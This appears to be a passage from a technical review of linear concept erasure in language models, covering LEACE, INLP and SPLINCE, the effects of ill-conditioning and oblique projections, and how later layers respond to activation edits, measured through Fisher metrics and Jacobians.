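| 8,000 | 0.572 | – | – |

An eraser given the true direction brought the synthetic AUROC to 0.499. The rest of the leakage in that column comes from having too few examples to estimate the direction accurately. The true class means differ by about 1.6, all of it in the first coordinate. With 100 examples, the typical error in each coordinate of the estimated difference is 0.2, which over 1,024 coordinates gives an error vector of length 6.4. The estimated direction is therefore about 76 degrees from the true one, and projecting it out leaves 97% of the true difference. With 8,000 examples, the angle is about 24 degrees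 and 41% remains. A linear attacker with unlimited data would then reach an AUROC of about 0.69. The measured 0.572 is lower because the attacker had only 2,000 training examples.

The real features show nearly the same trend. At 4,000 examples, leakage differs by only 0.004 between TouchMoment and the synthetic features, though their condition numbers differ by a factor of 310,000. The match is partly coincidence, since the concepts differ in strength and the erasers use different methods. Still, small samples could produce this much leakage even without ill-conditioning.

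An invertible linear map can make κ arbitrarily large without changing how much linear information LEACE leaves behind, which is another reason not to blame κ. Suppose we replace every activation x with Ax, where A is an invertible matrix, and refit LEACE on the same examples. The difference of means becomes Ad̂ and the covariance becomes AΣ̂Aᵀ, so the eraser P becomes APA⁻¹. The new edited activations are A times the old ones, so a linear classifier can make exactly the same predictions as before.

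This argument requires exact arithmetic and an invertible covariance estimate with no shrinkage or cutoff. Under those conditions, ill-conditioning causes problems mainly by changing how far the eraser moves an activation and how the later layers respond.

### Counting erased directions

LEACE removes a two-class concept in one edit. An older method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier, projects out its weight vector, trains another classifier on what remains, and repeats until the classifier fails. *LEACE* compares the two methods on part-of-speech tags in BERT, a 2018 language model. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, while LEACE removed 17. After INLP, a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common tag.

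INLP is wasteful because it uses the same vector to read the concept and to remove it. A least-squares classifier has a weight vector w proportional to Σ⁻¹d. Projecting out w changes the difference of means from d to

d − w(wᵀd)/(wᵀw)

which is zero only if w and d are parallel. That happens when d lies along a principal axis of the data, or when every direction has the same variance. LEACE also reads along Σ⁻¹d, but it moves the activation along d.

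Some researchers have used the number of rounds to measure how many dimensions a concept occupies. According to Jin and colleagues, the original INLP work described protected attributes as spanning dozens to hundreds of directions, and a 2026 analysis of video models interpreted tens of directions as a sign that physical variables are spread across the representation. Jin and colleagues prove that changing coordinates can change the count even when the concept stays the same.

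Their proof uses two independent standard normal variables, S and N, and a concept equal to the sign of S. The observed features are

x = (S + aN, N)

where a sets the amount of shear, a slanting of the coordinates. The shear loses no information, since subtracting a times the second feature from the first recovers S. The difference of means points along (1, 0) for every a, but the least-squares weight vector points along (1, −a).

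If a = 0, the two agree. One edit removes the concept and the count is one. If a is not zero, projecting out (1, −a) leaves only the direction (a, 1), along which the data have the value

aS + (1 + a²)N

up to scale. This still contains S, so a second edit is necessary, and it removes the last remaining dimension. The count is now two. Adding a ridge penalty to the classifier doesn't help, because it changes the weight vector to (1 + λ, −a), which is still not parallel to (1, 0). LEACE needs one edit for every a: it subtracts S from the first feature and leaves (aN, N).

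The effect occurs even when the covariance is well conditioned. With a = 0.25, the covariance has κ = 1.65, yet the exact count is already two. But very little survives the first edit. The best linear predictor of the concept explains 64% of its variance before the edit and about 3% afterwards. With a = 1, it explains 13% afterwards.

Whether a practical stopping rule detects the remainder depends on its threshold. Jin and colleagues reproduced the procedure from the video analysis on synthetic data with four features, where the target is an angle represented by its sine and cosine. They stopped when a new classifier explained less than 10% of the variance or its angular error was too large. With 4,000 examples, all 20 runs stopped after one round at shears of a = 0 and a = 0.25, and all 20 ran at least two rounds at every tested shear from 0.5 upwards. At a = 1, the runs averaged 5.75 rounds,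 with a limit of eight. Each round projects out two directions, so the procedure counted far more directions than the four that existed.

In another experiment, Jin and colleagues placed a concept that needs two dimensions in an eight-dimensional space and mixed the coordinates with matrices of known κ. They removed one direction at a time until the cross-covariance reached zero. This took two removals when κ was 1, and eight, the whole space, for all 50 matrices at each κ of 3, 10, 100 and 1,000. The count doesn't measure how severe the ill-conditioning is, because the exact stopping rule treats a tiny remainder and a large one alike, so the count is already at its maximum when κ is 3. When they measured angles using the covariance instead of the Euclidean metric, the count was two in every trial.

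The amount of surviving information does depend on κ. They applied similar mixing matrices to the V-JEPA2 features, ran ten rounds of removal, and undid the mixing before testing an attacker:

| κ of the mixing matrix | AUROC after ten rounds, Euclidean metric | AUROC after ten rounds, covariance metric |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.599 | 0.518 |
| 10 | 0.802 | 0.518 |
| 100 | 0.841 | 0.518 |
| 1,000 | 0.853 | 0.518 |

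Most of the rise in AUROC occurred by κ = 10. Rescaling each coordinate to unit variance after the mixing hardly reduced the rise, and the AUROC at κ = 10 was still 0.791. A badly tuned attacker was not responsible either. With a new attacker for every matrix and every round, the AUROC after ten rounds was 0.776 at κ = 10 and 0.665 without mixing, and it was higher with mixing in all 25 comparisons.

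The covariance metric gives the same results in all coordinate systems only if it uses the raw covariance estimate. Shrinking the estimate towards the identity or imposing a minimum eigenvalue brings back some dependence on the coordinates. Jin and colleagues caution that the covariance is not the only correct metric for a concept. Any metric that changes consistently with the coordinates gives a stable count.

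### When exact erasure removes everything

A two-class label has only one direction of cross-covariance to remove, and a label with k classes has at most k − 1. A concept that is itself a long vector can have many more. In *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026) studied what medical models learn from raw data beyond the features that clinicians use. One approach is to treat a vector of the clinicians' features as the concept and erase it from the model's representation.

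In their example, this destroys the whole representation. The model's four coordinates contain independent factors S, A, F₁ and F₂, and the expert vector has one coordinate for each factor.

| Factor | Variance in the model's representation | Correlation with the expert's version | Covariance with the expert's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| A | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| F₁ | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
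| F₂ | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.006 |

The cross-covariance matrix C is diagonal with no zeros on its diagonal, so it is invertible. The only map satisfying PC = 0 is therefore P = 0, and LEACE replaces every activation with the mean. It discards F₁ completely, although the expert's version accounts for only 9% of the variance of F₁. The covariance of 0.003 adds one erased direction, just as the covariance of 2 does.

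Better conditioning would not prevent this. If every factor had variance 1, C would still be invertible and the eraser would still remove everything. The eraser leaves F₁ intact if F₁ has exactly zero covariance with the concept, and removes it completely otherwise. This discontinuity makes the problem ill-posed in Hadamard's sense. With real data, sampling error alone makes almost every estimated covariance nonzero. So if the concept has at least as many coordinates as the activation, an eraser fitted to enough examples will typically remove the whole activation, even if the concept and activation are unrelated.

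A practical method therefore needs a rule for when to treat a weak association as zero. Tello Ayala and colleagues add a ridge term to each covariance, whiten both vectors, and compute the singular values of the whitened cross-covariance. Without the ridge, these are the canonical correlations, which in the example are 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. Their method removes only directions whose singular value is at least a threshold τ. Any τ above 0.3 and up to 0.7 removes S and A and keeps F₁ and F₂.

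They also trained neural networks on synthetic images containing the same four factors, with τ = 0.4 and a correlation of 0.95 for A. Over five runs, a linear predictor recovered on average 5% of the variance of A, 71% of F₁ and 64% of F₂ from the edited representation. A quadratic predictor still recovered 82% of A, so the edit removed A only linearly.

The threshold τ makes the eraser stable only if no singular value lies too close to it. Tello Ayala and colleagues prove that, when there is a gap around τ between the removed and retained singular values and the covariance errors are small enough, the error in the eraser is at most a constant times the covariance errors. The constant grows as the gap narrows and as the smallest regularised variance shrinks, and it includes the same power of 1.5 as the whitening bound.

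An error in the whitened matrix changes each singular value by at most the size of that error. If the singular values are 0.7 and 0.3 and the threshold τ is 0.5, any error below 0.2 leaves the selection unchanged. If τ is 0.31, an error just above 0.01 can push the value of 0.3 over the threshold, making the eraser remove an extra direction. When the covariance is nearly singular, whitening can turn a small covariance error into an error of that size and so change the number of directions the eraser removes.

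## Erasers that move unusual inputs a long way

LEACE makes the smallest mean squared edit that achieves linear guarding. It averages over the fitting data, so the mean is a poor guide to how far the eraser will move an activation that combines familiar values in an unfamiliar way. When the covariance is ill-conditioned, the eraser can move such an activation much further than it moves any activation in the fitting data.

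### Why the smallest average edit is usually oblique

Let a be the cross-covariance of a two-class concept, which is parallel to the difference between the class means, and let x be an activation measured from the mean. Every projection that removes a and no other direction has the form

x − a(wᵀx), with wᵀa = 1

The weight vector w determines how much of a to subtract from each activation. Linear guarding only requires the map to send a to zero, so the designer can choose which subspace the edited activations lie in. An orthogonal projection, in which w is parallel to a, moves each activation to the nearest point of the subspace perpendicular to a. *LEACE* says earlier researchers assumed that erasers should take this form because it changes the activations least.

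The mean squared edit is ‖a‖²wᵀΣw, which is smallest when w is parallel to Σ⁻¹a. Σ⁻¹a is parallel to a only if a is an eigenvector of Σ, so otherwise the best eraser is an oblique projection.

*LEACE* gives a small example. The concept Z and a variable X₁ are independent, and each equals 1 or −1 with equal probability. The activation is (X₁, X₂), where X₂ = X₁ + Z. Only the second coordinate contains information about Z, so a = (0, 1). The orthogonal eraser sets x₂ to zero, for a mean squared edit of 2. The oblique eraser replaces x₂ with x₁, which predicts part of x₂ but is independent of Z. This changes x₂ by Z, so the mean squared edit is 1.

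The oblique eraser's advantage grows when X₁ explains more of X₂. Let X₂ = tX₁ + Z with t = 10. The covariance matrix has rows (1, 10) and (10, 101), and its κ is about 10,400. The oblique eraser replaces x₂ with 10x₁. Its mean squared edit is still 1, while the orthogonal eraser's is 101. The table shows how both erasers change two ordinary activations and two that never occur in the fitting data.

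| Activation | After the oblique eraser | Distance moved | After the orthogonal eraser | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 11), ordinary | (1, 10) | 1 | (1, 0) | 11 |
| (1, 9), ordinary | (1, 10) | 1 | (1, 0) | 9 |
| (1, 0), unusual | (1, 10) | 10 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (1, −10), unusual | (1, 10) | 20 | (1, 0) | 10 |

The oblique eraser moves the unusual input (1, 0) by ten times the input's length, while the orthogonal eraser does not move it. So an eraser whose edits are small on average on the fitting data can still make large edits to other inputs.

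### How large the gain can get

In this notation, the two-class LEACE formula subtracts Qx from a centred activation x, where

Q = a(Σ⁻¹a)ᵀ / (aᵀΣ⁻¹a)

Among activations of length one, Q stretches the one parallel to Σ⁻¹a the most. Its largest gain is therefore

‖Q‖ = ‖a‖‖Σ⁻¹a‖ / (aᵀΣ⁻¹a) = 1/cos θ

where θ is the angle between a and Σ⁻¹a. For t = 10 the angle is 84.3 degrees and the gain is √101, or about 10.05. The eraser itself, I − Q, has the same largest gain.

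The condition number limits this gain. Let m and M be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of Σ⁻¹, so that κ = M/m. Every eigenvalue λ lies between them, so (λ − m)(M − λ) is never negative, which means that

λ² + mM ≤ (m + M)λ

Multiplying this by the squared component of a along each eigenvector and adding up gives

‖Σ⁻¹a‖² + mM‖a‖² ≤ (m + M)aᵀΣ⁻¹a

The left side is at least 2√(mM)‖a‖‖Σ⁻¹a‖, because the sum of two squares is at least twice the product of the numbers squared. Dividing through gives a form of the Kantorovich–Wielandt inequality:

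1/cos θ ≤ (κ + 1) / (2√κ)

For large κ the right side is about √κ/2.

The bound is a worst case over concept directions. A concept along a principal axis has a gain of 1 however large κ is. In the t = 10 example, the bound is 51, about five times the actual gain. To reach the bound, a must lie in the plane of the axes with the highest and lowest variance, with components proportional to the standard deviations along them. The earlier example with Σ = diag(1, 0.01) and d = (1, 0.1) meets this condition, so its gain equals the bound of 5.05. For the video features that Jin and colleagues took from 100DOH, where κ was 9.1×10⁴, the bound is about 151, but the actual gain depends on the concept's direction.

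Sampling error tends to push a towards the bad directions. In a difference of means, the error along each principal axis is typically proportional to the standard deviation along that axis, the same pattern as in the worst case. If a were nothing but sampling error in a space of many dimensions, and Σ were known exactly, the gain would be close to

√(average variance × average of 1/variance)

If the variances are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 down to 0.0001, the gain is about 11 for a direction made of sampling error, about 2 for a direction chosen uniformly at random, and 50 in the worst case. A small fitting sample can therefore make an eraser more oblique, as well as leave part of the concept in the representation.

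### Are such inputs rare?

A defender of LEACE can reply that an input like (1, 0) never occurs in the example. For data like the fitting data, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at most 1% of activations move more than ten times the root-mean-square edit. The true share is often far smaller, though 1% of 4.2 million tokens would still be 42,000.

A second inequality covers individual activations from any source. For the exact LEACE eraser,

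distance moved ≤ root-mean-square edit × √((x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ))

The last factor is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation is from the mean in standard deviations, taking correlations into account. It is √2 for all four ordinary activations in the example and about 10 for (1, 0). Simpler checks would miss (1, 0) because only the combination of its coordinates is unusual. Its first coordinate is a common value, its second is the average, and it is shorter than any activation in the fitting data.

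Unusual combinations become common when the correlations change. Suppose someone fits both erasers with t = 10 and then applies them to new text in which X₂ = sX₁ + Z. Both still remove Z completely, but their mean squared edits change:

| Slope s in the new text | Oblique eraser | Orthogonal eraser |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 101 |
| 9 | 2 | 82 |
| 5 | 26 | 26 |
| 0 | 101 | 1 |
| −10 | 401 | 101 |

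The oblique eraser tolerates a modest shift and loses its advantage once the slope falls below 5.

An earlier edit can also produce unusual inputs. If a researcher first sets x₂ to zero to see what the model does without it, every activation becomes (1, 0) or (−1, 0). An oblique eraser applied afterwards writes 10 or −10 back into x₂ and largely undoes the first edit.

A long move is not always harmful, though. The point (1, 10) lies halfway between two ordinary activations, while the orthogonal eraser maps both of those activations to (1, 0), far from anything in the fitting data. Both erasers keep the same information, the value of x₁, but their outputs can affect the later layers differently because those layers were trained on activations of a certain kind. It is not obvious in advance which output will disrupt their computation more.

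### Erasing at every layer

A model can recompute an erased concept from other token positions or from nonlinear traces of it, so a single eraser may not keep the concept out of later layers. *LEACE* therefore introduced concept scrubbing, which applies an eraser at every layer. Earlier work with INLP edited one layer at a time, because INLP removes so many directions that using it at several layers made the output gibberish.

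Each eraser changes the activations that reach the next one. If researchers fitted all the erasers on the unedited model and then applied them together, every eraser after the first would receive activations unlike those it was fitted on. Concept scrubbing avoids this by working from the first layer to the last. At each layer, it fits an eraser, applies it, passes the edited activations through the layer, and fits the next eraser on the output.

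The part-of-speech experiment described earlier used this procedure, and the table gives the results for all seven models. The loss is in bits per byte, which is the logarithm of the perplexity. The random control projects out a random subspace with as many dimensions as the concept. The last column is the loss of a predictor that uses only each token's frequency.

| Model | Unedited | Random control | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
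|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

SAL, which uses an orthogonal projection, left all seven models worse than the frequency predictor, and LEACE left three of them worse. *LEACE* concludes that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated how much the models rely on part of speech. The LEACE figures may be overestimates too. The random control is an orthogonal projection, so it measures the damage from losing a few directions but not from moving some activations a long way. A loss averaged over millions of tokens can't separate these two kinds of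 damage either.

In the early runs, LEACE's oblique projection made the length of the activations grow at certain layers of some models until the computation overflowed and returned NaN ("not a number"). This never happened with SAL. *LEACE* explains that an oblique projection, unlike an orthogonal one, can lengthen a vector.

Different projections applied in sequence can amplify each other, even though repeating the same projection has no further effect. Suppose one layer's eraser replaces x₂ with 10x₁, the next layer's replaces x₁ with 10x₂, and nothing rescales the activation in between. The input (1, 0) becomes (1, 10) and then (100, 10). If later layers keep alternating these two erasers, each one multiplies the activation's length by ten.

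*LEACE* fixes this by limiting the trace of the covariance, which is the total variance of the activations. If erasure increases the trace, the method mixes the eraser with an orthogonal one until the trace equals its original value. Mixing preserves guarding because both erasers send the cross-covariance to zero, and so does any mixture of them. In practice, this stopped the divergence.

It is less clear why the constraint worked. With the exact LEACE formula, the removed and kept parts of an activation are uncorrelated over the fitting data, so their variances add up to the original variance and the trace cannot rise. In the t = 10 example, it falls from 102 to 101. The constraint can therefore take effect on the fitting data only if the computed eraser differs from the exact one. Rounding can cause this when the covariance is nearly singular, so numerical error was probably part of the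 problem. The eraser in the example also satisfies the constraint but still sends (1, 0) to (1, 10), so limiting the trace does not protect unusual inputs.

The warning about growing activations is in an appendix to the paper but not in the README of the concept-erasure library, EleutherAI's *Least-Squares Concept Erasure (LEACE)*. The README also doesn't describe the trace constraint. Anyone who feeds erased activations back into a model should check that the fitting code applies the constraint.

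### Preserving a task at the same time

Erasing a concept can also remove information that a task needs. If most nurses in a set of biographies are women, erasing gender removes part of what identifies nurses. SPLINCE, a 2025 method by Holstege and colleagues, adds a constraint to prevent this. Let c be the cross-covariance of the activations with the task label. SPLINCE makes the smallest average edit that sends a to zero and leaves c unchanged. The weight vector w must therefore satisfy wᵀc = 0 as well as wᵀa = 1.

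The extra condition can make the projection more oblique. In the t = 10 example, suppose the task label is 1 or −1 and has correlations of 0.1 with X₁ and 0.5 with Z. Then c = (0.1, 1.5), and the only weight vector that meets both conditions is (−15, 1). SPLINCE replaces x₂ with 15x₁, using a larger multiple of X₁ to make up for the covariance that Z supplied. The gain rises from 10 to 15, the mean squared edit rises from 1 to 26, and the unusual input (1, 0) now moves by 15.

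The projection can also become less oblique. If the label's correlation with Z is −0.5, SPLINCE replaces x₂ with 5x₁, and the gain falls to about 5. The mean squared edit is still 26, because adding a constraint cannot lower the minimum mean squared edit.

This risk remains even when the covariance is well-conditioned. As with the overlapping concepts earlier, the gain is at least 1/sin ψ, where ψ is the angle between a and c. When ψ is 5 degrees, the gain is at least 11.5, even if the covariance is the identity and LEACE's gain is 1.

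Whether the task constraint justifies this drawback depends on what happens after the edit. SPLINCE and LEACE remove the same direction, so each one's output is a linear function of the other's. In the example, SPLINCE produces (x₁, 15x₁) and LEACE produces (x₁, 10x₁). A linear classifier trained on either output can make the same predictions, apart from the effects of regularisation or incomplete training.

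*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) compares several erasers on four datasets by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the classifier does worst. LEACE and SPLINCE had identical scores on three: 13.71% on Waterbirds, 50.45% on DIAL-Mention and 52.59% on Jigsaw. On the fourth, Bias in Bios, LEACE scored 59.47% and SPLINCE 58.98%. The Waterbirds score was 56.54% before erasure, so SPLINCE did not prevent a large loss on that dataset by preserving the covariance with the task. SPLINCE is more useful when the layers after the edit stay fixed and cannot adapt to a rescaled coordinate, but moving an unusual input a long way can also change the model's behaviour in those conditions.

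## How strongly the later layers respond to an edit

Wang and colleagues derive a single matrix that measures how strongly the later layers respond to an edit in any direction. They use it to choose steering directions that disturb unrelated predictions as little as possible.

### From an edit to a change in the next-token distribution

The response is a change in the model's next-token distribution, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of such a change. If the model gives token y probability p(y) before the edit and q(y) after it, then

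KL = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

where the sum runs over all tokens. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. KL is zero if the edit changes nothing. If two tokens start out equally likely and the edit moves them to 0.25 and 0.75, KL is 0.14 nats.

Let z be the activation that reaches the unembedding matrix, and let w_y be the row of that matrix for token y. The token's logit is w_yᵀz, and its probability is

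p(y) = exp(w_yᵀz − a(z)), where a(z) = log Σ exp(w_yᵀz)

If the edit changes z by Δ, substituting both distributions into the definition gives

KL = a(z + Δ) − a(z) − w̄ᵀΔ

where w̄ is the average unembedding row, weighted by p. The gradient of a is also w̄, so the first-order terms cancel and KL is approximately ½ΔᵀHΔ. Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of a, which equals the covariance of the unembedding rows when tokens occur with probabilities p. A small edit δ at an earlier layer changes z by about Jδ, so

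KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, where G = JᵀHJ

This matrix G is the pullback Fisher metric.

H depends on how confident the model is. With only two possible tokens, one of which has probability p, H is p(1 − p) times the outer product of w₁ − w₂ with itself. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the tokens are equally likely and 0.0099 when one has a probability of 99%. The same small change in z therefore produces about 1/25 as much KL in the second case.

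Along the eigenvectors of G, the formula becomes

KL ≈ ½ Σ gᵢδᵢ²

where gᵢ is an eigenvalue and δᵢ is the component of the edit along its eigenvector. An error in an edit matters only to the extent that it has components with large eigenvalues. As Wang and colleagues point out, the angle between a fitted edit and the ideal one can therefore be misleading, since a large angle may come entirely from directions that hardly affect the output. Each eigenvalue is the square of a gain, so a κ of 10⁸ for G means that the gains differ by a factor of 10⁴.

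### Why the bound does not show that conditioning worsens

Let Gₗ be the metric at layer l and Lₗ the Jacobian of that layer alone. By the chain rule,

Gₗ = LₗᵀGₗ₊₁Lₗ

For a vector v of length one, vᵀGₗv is therefore the value of Gₗ₊₁ on the vector Lₗv. This value is at most the largest eigenvalue of Gₗ₊₁ times the square of the layer's largest gain, and at least the smallest eigenvalue times the square of the smallest gain. Dividing the two limits gives the bound that Wang and colleagues prove:

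κ(Gₗ) ≤ κ(Gₗ₊₁) · κ(Lₗ)²

In the earlier example with 20 layers, whose gains differed by a factor of up to 55, κ(G) could grow by a factor of about 3,000.

Under this bound, conditioning can worsen towards the earlier layers, but it doesn't have to. Suppose Gₗ₊₁ = diag(1, 0.01), so its κ is 100, and layer l stretches one coordinate tenfold and leaves the other unchanged. The layer's own κ is 10 whichever coordinate it stretches, so the bound is 10,000. If it stretches the first coordinate, Gₗ is diag(100, 0.01) and κ reaches the bound. If it stretches the second, Gₗ is the identity and κ falls to 1.

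### What the measurements of G show

Wang and colleagues computed G exactly for GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 coordinates. The exact computation takes too much compute for Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, whose activations have 4,096. For these models, they multiplied 70 random vectors by G without forming the matrix and used the results to recover its 50 strongest directions.

They also report the effective rank. To compute it, they divide the eigenvalues by their sum, take the entropy of the result, and exponentiate that entropy. The effective rank equals n when n eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, and approaches 1 when one eigenvalue dominates. The table gives medians over about 100 to 300 contexts per layer.

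| Model and layer | κ of G | Effective rank | Share of all dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 3 | 9.5×10⁷ | 18.2 | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | 7.1×10⁷ | 28.6 | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 9 | 5.0×10⁷ | 116.5 | 15.2% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 11 | 4.9×10⁷ | 131.0 | 17.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 8 | 1.2×10⁴ (top 50 directions) | 4.25 | 0.10% |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | 4.0×10³ (top 50 directions) | 5.63 | 0.14% |
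| Llama-3-8B, layer 24 | 3.9×10³ (top 50 directions) | 4.45 | 0.11% |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 6 | 1.2×10⁵ (top 50 directions) | 3.15 | 0.08% |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 1.8×10⁴ (top 50 directions) | 4.54 | 0.11% |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 27 | 2.9×10³ (top 50 directions) | 6.07 | 0.15% |

In all three models, κ is larger at the earlier layers. In GPT-2 Small, though, it only doubles between layer 11 and layer 3, so most of the ill-conditioning is already present close to the output. The effective rank changes more, falling from 131 to 18. H is the same whichever layer is edited, so this fall must come from the Jacobian.

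The condition numbers for the larger models compare the strongest direction with roughly the fiftieth strongest and leave out the remaining 4,046. They are therefore not comparable with GPT-2 Small's and don't show that larger models are better conditioned. The GPT-2 figures are uncertain too. Wang and colleagues describe G as rank-deficient, which would make κ infinite if the zero eigenvalues counted. A κ near 10⁸ also means that the smallest eigenvalue is about 10⁸ times smaller than the largest, and single-precision arithmetic keeps only about seven digits. The effective rank is more reliable because tiny eigenvalues barely affect it.

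The choice of contexts probably lowered the effective rank in the larger models. The study was about verb endings and used only contexts in which the three most likely next tokens were all forms of the chosen verbs and had a combined probability of at least 70%. If only k tokens have nonzero probability, H and G each have rank at most k − 1. Contexts with many plausible continuations might therefore give a higher effective rank.

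These spectra show that few directions matter much to the output, which implies that the later layers dampen most edits rather than amplify them. For example, if G had five equal positive eigenvalues and 4,091 zeros, a random edit would on average produce about 1/800 of the KL of an equally long edit along a sensitive direction.

The metric also gives a simple interpretation of Lee and Heimersheim's 2024 finding that random edits to GPT-2 small have more effect when they have the same covariance as real activations. To second order, random edits with covariance C produce an average KL of ½ tr(GC), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Edits with the same total variance but no preferred direction produce ½ tr(G) tr(C)/d, where d is the number of coordinates. The first average KL is larger when high-variance directions overlap with sensitive ones more than they would by chance.

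### Jacobians of single layers and of the whole stack

G combines the Jacobian with the token probabilities, so its low effective rank could come from either. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) measured Jacobians up to the final residual stream, which leave out the token probabilities. The measurements covered Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using 1,000 text samples from WikiText-2.

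In Llama, a single layer's κ was about 10⁶ in layers 0–4, between 10² and 10³ in layers 5–19, and between 10⁵ and 10⁶ in layers 20–31. Even with the low end of each range, the bound on κ(G) at layer 8 exceeds 10¹⁶⁰, which is too large to be informative.

The bound is so loose partly because a product of Jacobians reaches it only if each layer's most stretched outputs lie along the directions that the next layer stretches most. Fernando and Guitchounts compared the 64 strongest output directions of each layer with the 64 strongest input directions of the next. The overlap was at or near 1.6%, the value expected by chance.

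The layers can concentrate the response even without this alignment. The effective rank of the squared gains was about 436 for Llama's last layer alone, but 6.7 for the product of all 32 layers. For the product of Gemma's 42 layers, it was 5.9. The low effective rank of G therefore doesn't come only from the token probabilities.

OLMo's developers released checkpoints from different stages of training, so the effect of training can be separated from that of the architecture. The product of all the layers had an effective rank of about 326 with random weights and about 42 by the end of pretraining. Training therefore accounts for much of the concentration.

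The eigenvalues of a Jacobian do not reveal this concentration. The matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) has two eigenvalues of 1, but because of the off-diagonal 10, its gains are about 10.1 and 0.1, and κ is about 102. Any square matrix takes a similar triangular form in a suitable orthonormal basis, with its eigenvalues on the diagonal. Fernando and Guitchounts removed the off-diagonal part from every layer's Jacobian and multiplied the resulting matrices together. In Llama, this raised the effective rank of the product from 7.1 to 45.4, while doubling the off-diagonal part instead lowered it to 2.5. A stability analysis based only on eigenvalues can therefore miss much of the difference in gain between directions.

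The Jacobian changes from one text to another, so Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, average it over 1,000 prompts and all later token positions. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the singular values of this average Jacobian decay rapidly. Noroozi et al. call the 1,536 strongest of its 2,304 directions "live" and the rest "quiet".

Averaging over prompts can make a direction look quieter than it is. If an edit raises an output by 5 on half the prompts and lowers it by 5 on the other half, its average effect is zero. Shafran and Geva found that a direction can promote a concept in one context and suppress it in another, so such cancellation could occur in practice. Noroozi and colleagues also caution that quiet directions can still matter in particular contexts.

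### What normalisation and residual connections do to an edit

The RMSNorm step before each attention or MLP block divides the activation by its root-mean-square size r. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, write out its Jacobian. A small edit δ to an activation x changes the normalised activation by

(δ − the component of δ along x) / r

Normalisation removes the part of an edit that only changes the activation's length, r, and divides the rest by r. If x = (100, 0), adding (10, 0) has no effect on the input to the next block, while adding (0, 10) rotates that input by 5.7 degrees. If the activation were ten times as long, adding (0, 10) would rotate the input by only about 0.6 degrees.

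The residual connection carries the whole edit past the block, including the part that normalisation removed. If B is the Jacobian of the normalised block, the edit leaves the layer as δ + Bδ, and its squared length is

‖δ‖² + ‖Bδ‖² + 2δᵀBδ

A block can therefore enlarge the edit, leave it unchanged or cancel it. If Bδ is perpendicular to δ and equally long, the edit grows by 41%. If Bδ = −δ, it disappears. If δ is parallel to x, then Bδ is zero and the edit passes through unchanged, though it may still affect a later block because the stream will have changed direction by then. Wang and colleagues note that normalisation inside these layers doesn't add new directions of zero gain to the metric, because the residual connection bypasses it. Only the normalisation just before the unembedding has no residual connection around it.

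Jaca and colleagues measured the MLP and attention separately in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Both had a largest gain above 1 at every layer, and the MLP's average squared gain was above 1 in all but the first few layers. Attention transmits an edit in two ways: it mixes the edited activations using the existing attention weights, and the edit changes those weights. Mixing can't enlarge an edit beyond the gain of the attention head's weight matrices, so the rest of the amplification comes from the change in attention weights.

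The gains inside a block apply to the normalised input, so a gain above 1 doesn't necessarily make the edit grow in the residual stream. Jaca and colleagues therefore also moved a token's starting activation by a small distance and followed the difference through the complete layers. The difference grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last ones. In the middle layers, its size was proportional to the initial distance raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, consistent with the exponent of 1 expected from a linear response. This relationship broke down below a certain distance, where rounding in the 16-bit arithmetic produced differences of its own. A 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4 model gave qualitatively the same results.

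Normalisation removes changes in length, so later layers should respond more to a change in an activation's direction than in its length. Guda tested this in ten instruction-tuned models with edits about an eighth of the way through the network. He edited the part of the activation that remains after removing the predicted token's direction and a few directions of high variance. One edit shuffled the coordinates of this remainder and flipped some of their signs, which scrambled its direction but preserved its length. This moved the next-token distribution by 2.8 nats on average. The other edit halved the remainder and moved the distribution by 0.047 nats, about 60 times less. When the models wrote whole replies, 6.1% were identical to the unedited reply after scrambling and 38.8% after halving.

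However, scrambling is the larger edit. It moves the remainder by about 1.41 times its length, while halving moves it by 0.5 times. If KL grew with the square of the distance, this difference would explain a factor of 8 out of the 60. That estimate is rough, because the quadratic formula is probably inaccurate for edits this large. Size is probably not the whole explanation, though, because Guda cites a study of Pythia models in which Vardhan and Sai Teja made the two kinds of edit equally long and still found that changes in direction did much more damage.

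Later layers can also undo much of an edit. In another test, Guda rotated the few directions that varied most between prompts, turning that part of the activation by about 102 degrees. By the second-to-last layer, it was back within 2 degrees of its original direction in all seven models that don't use mixture-of-experts. This recovery doesn't require active correction, because if later layers add 30 units in the original direction, a leftover error of 1 unit at right angles changes the final angle by only 1.9 degrees.

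### Does sensitivity predict whether steering works?

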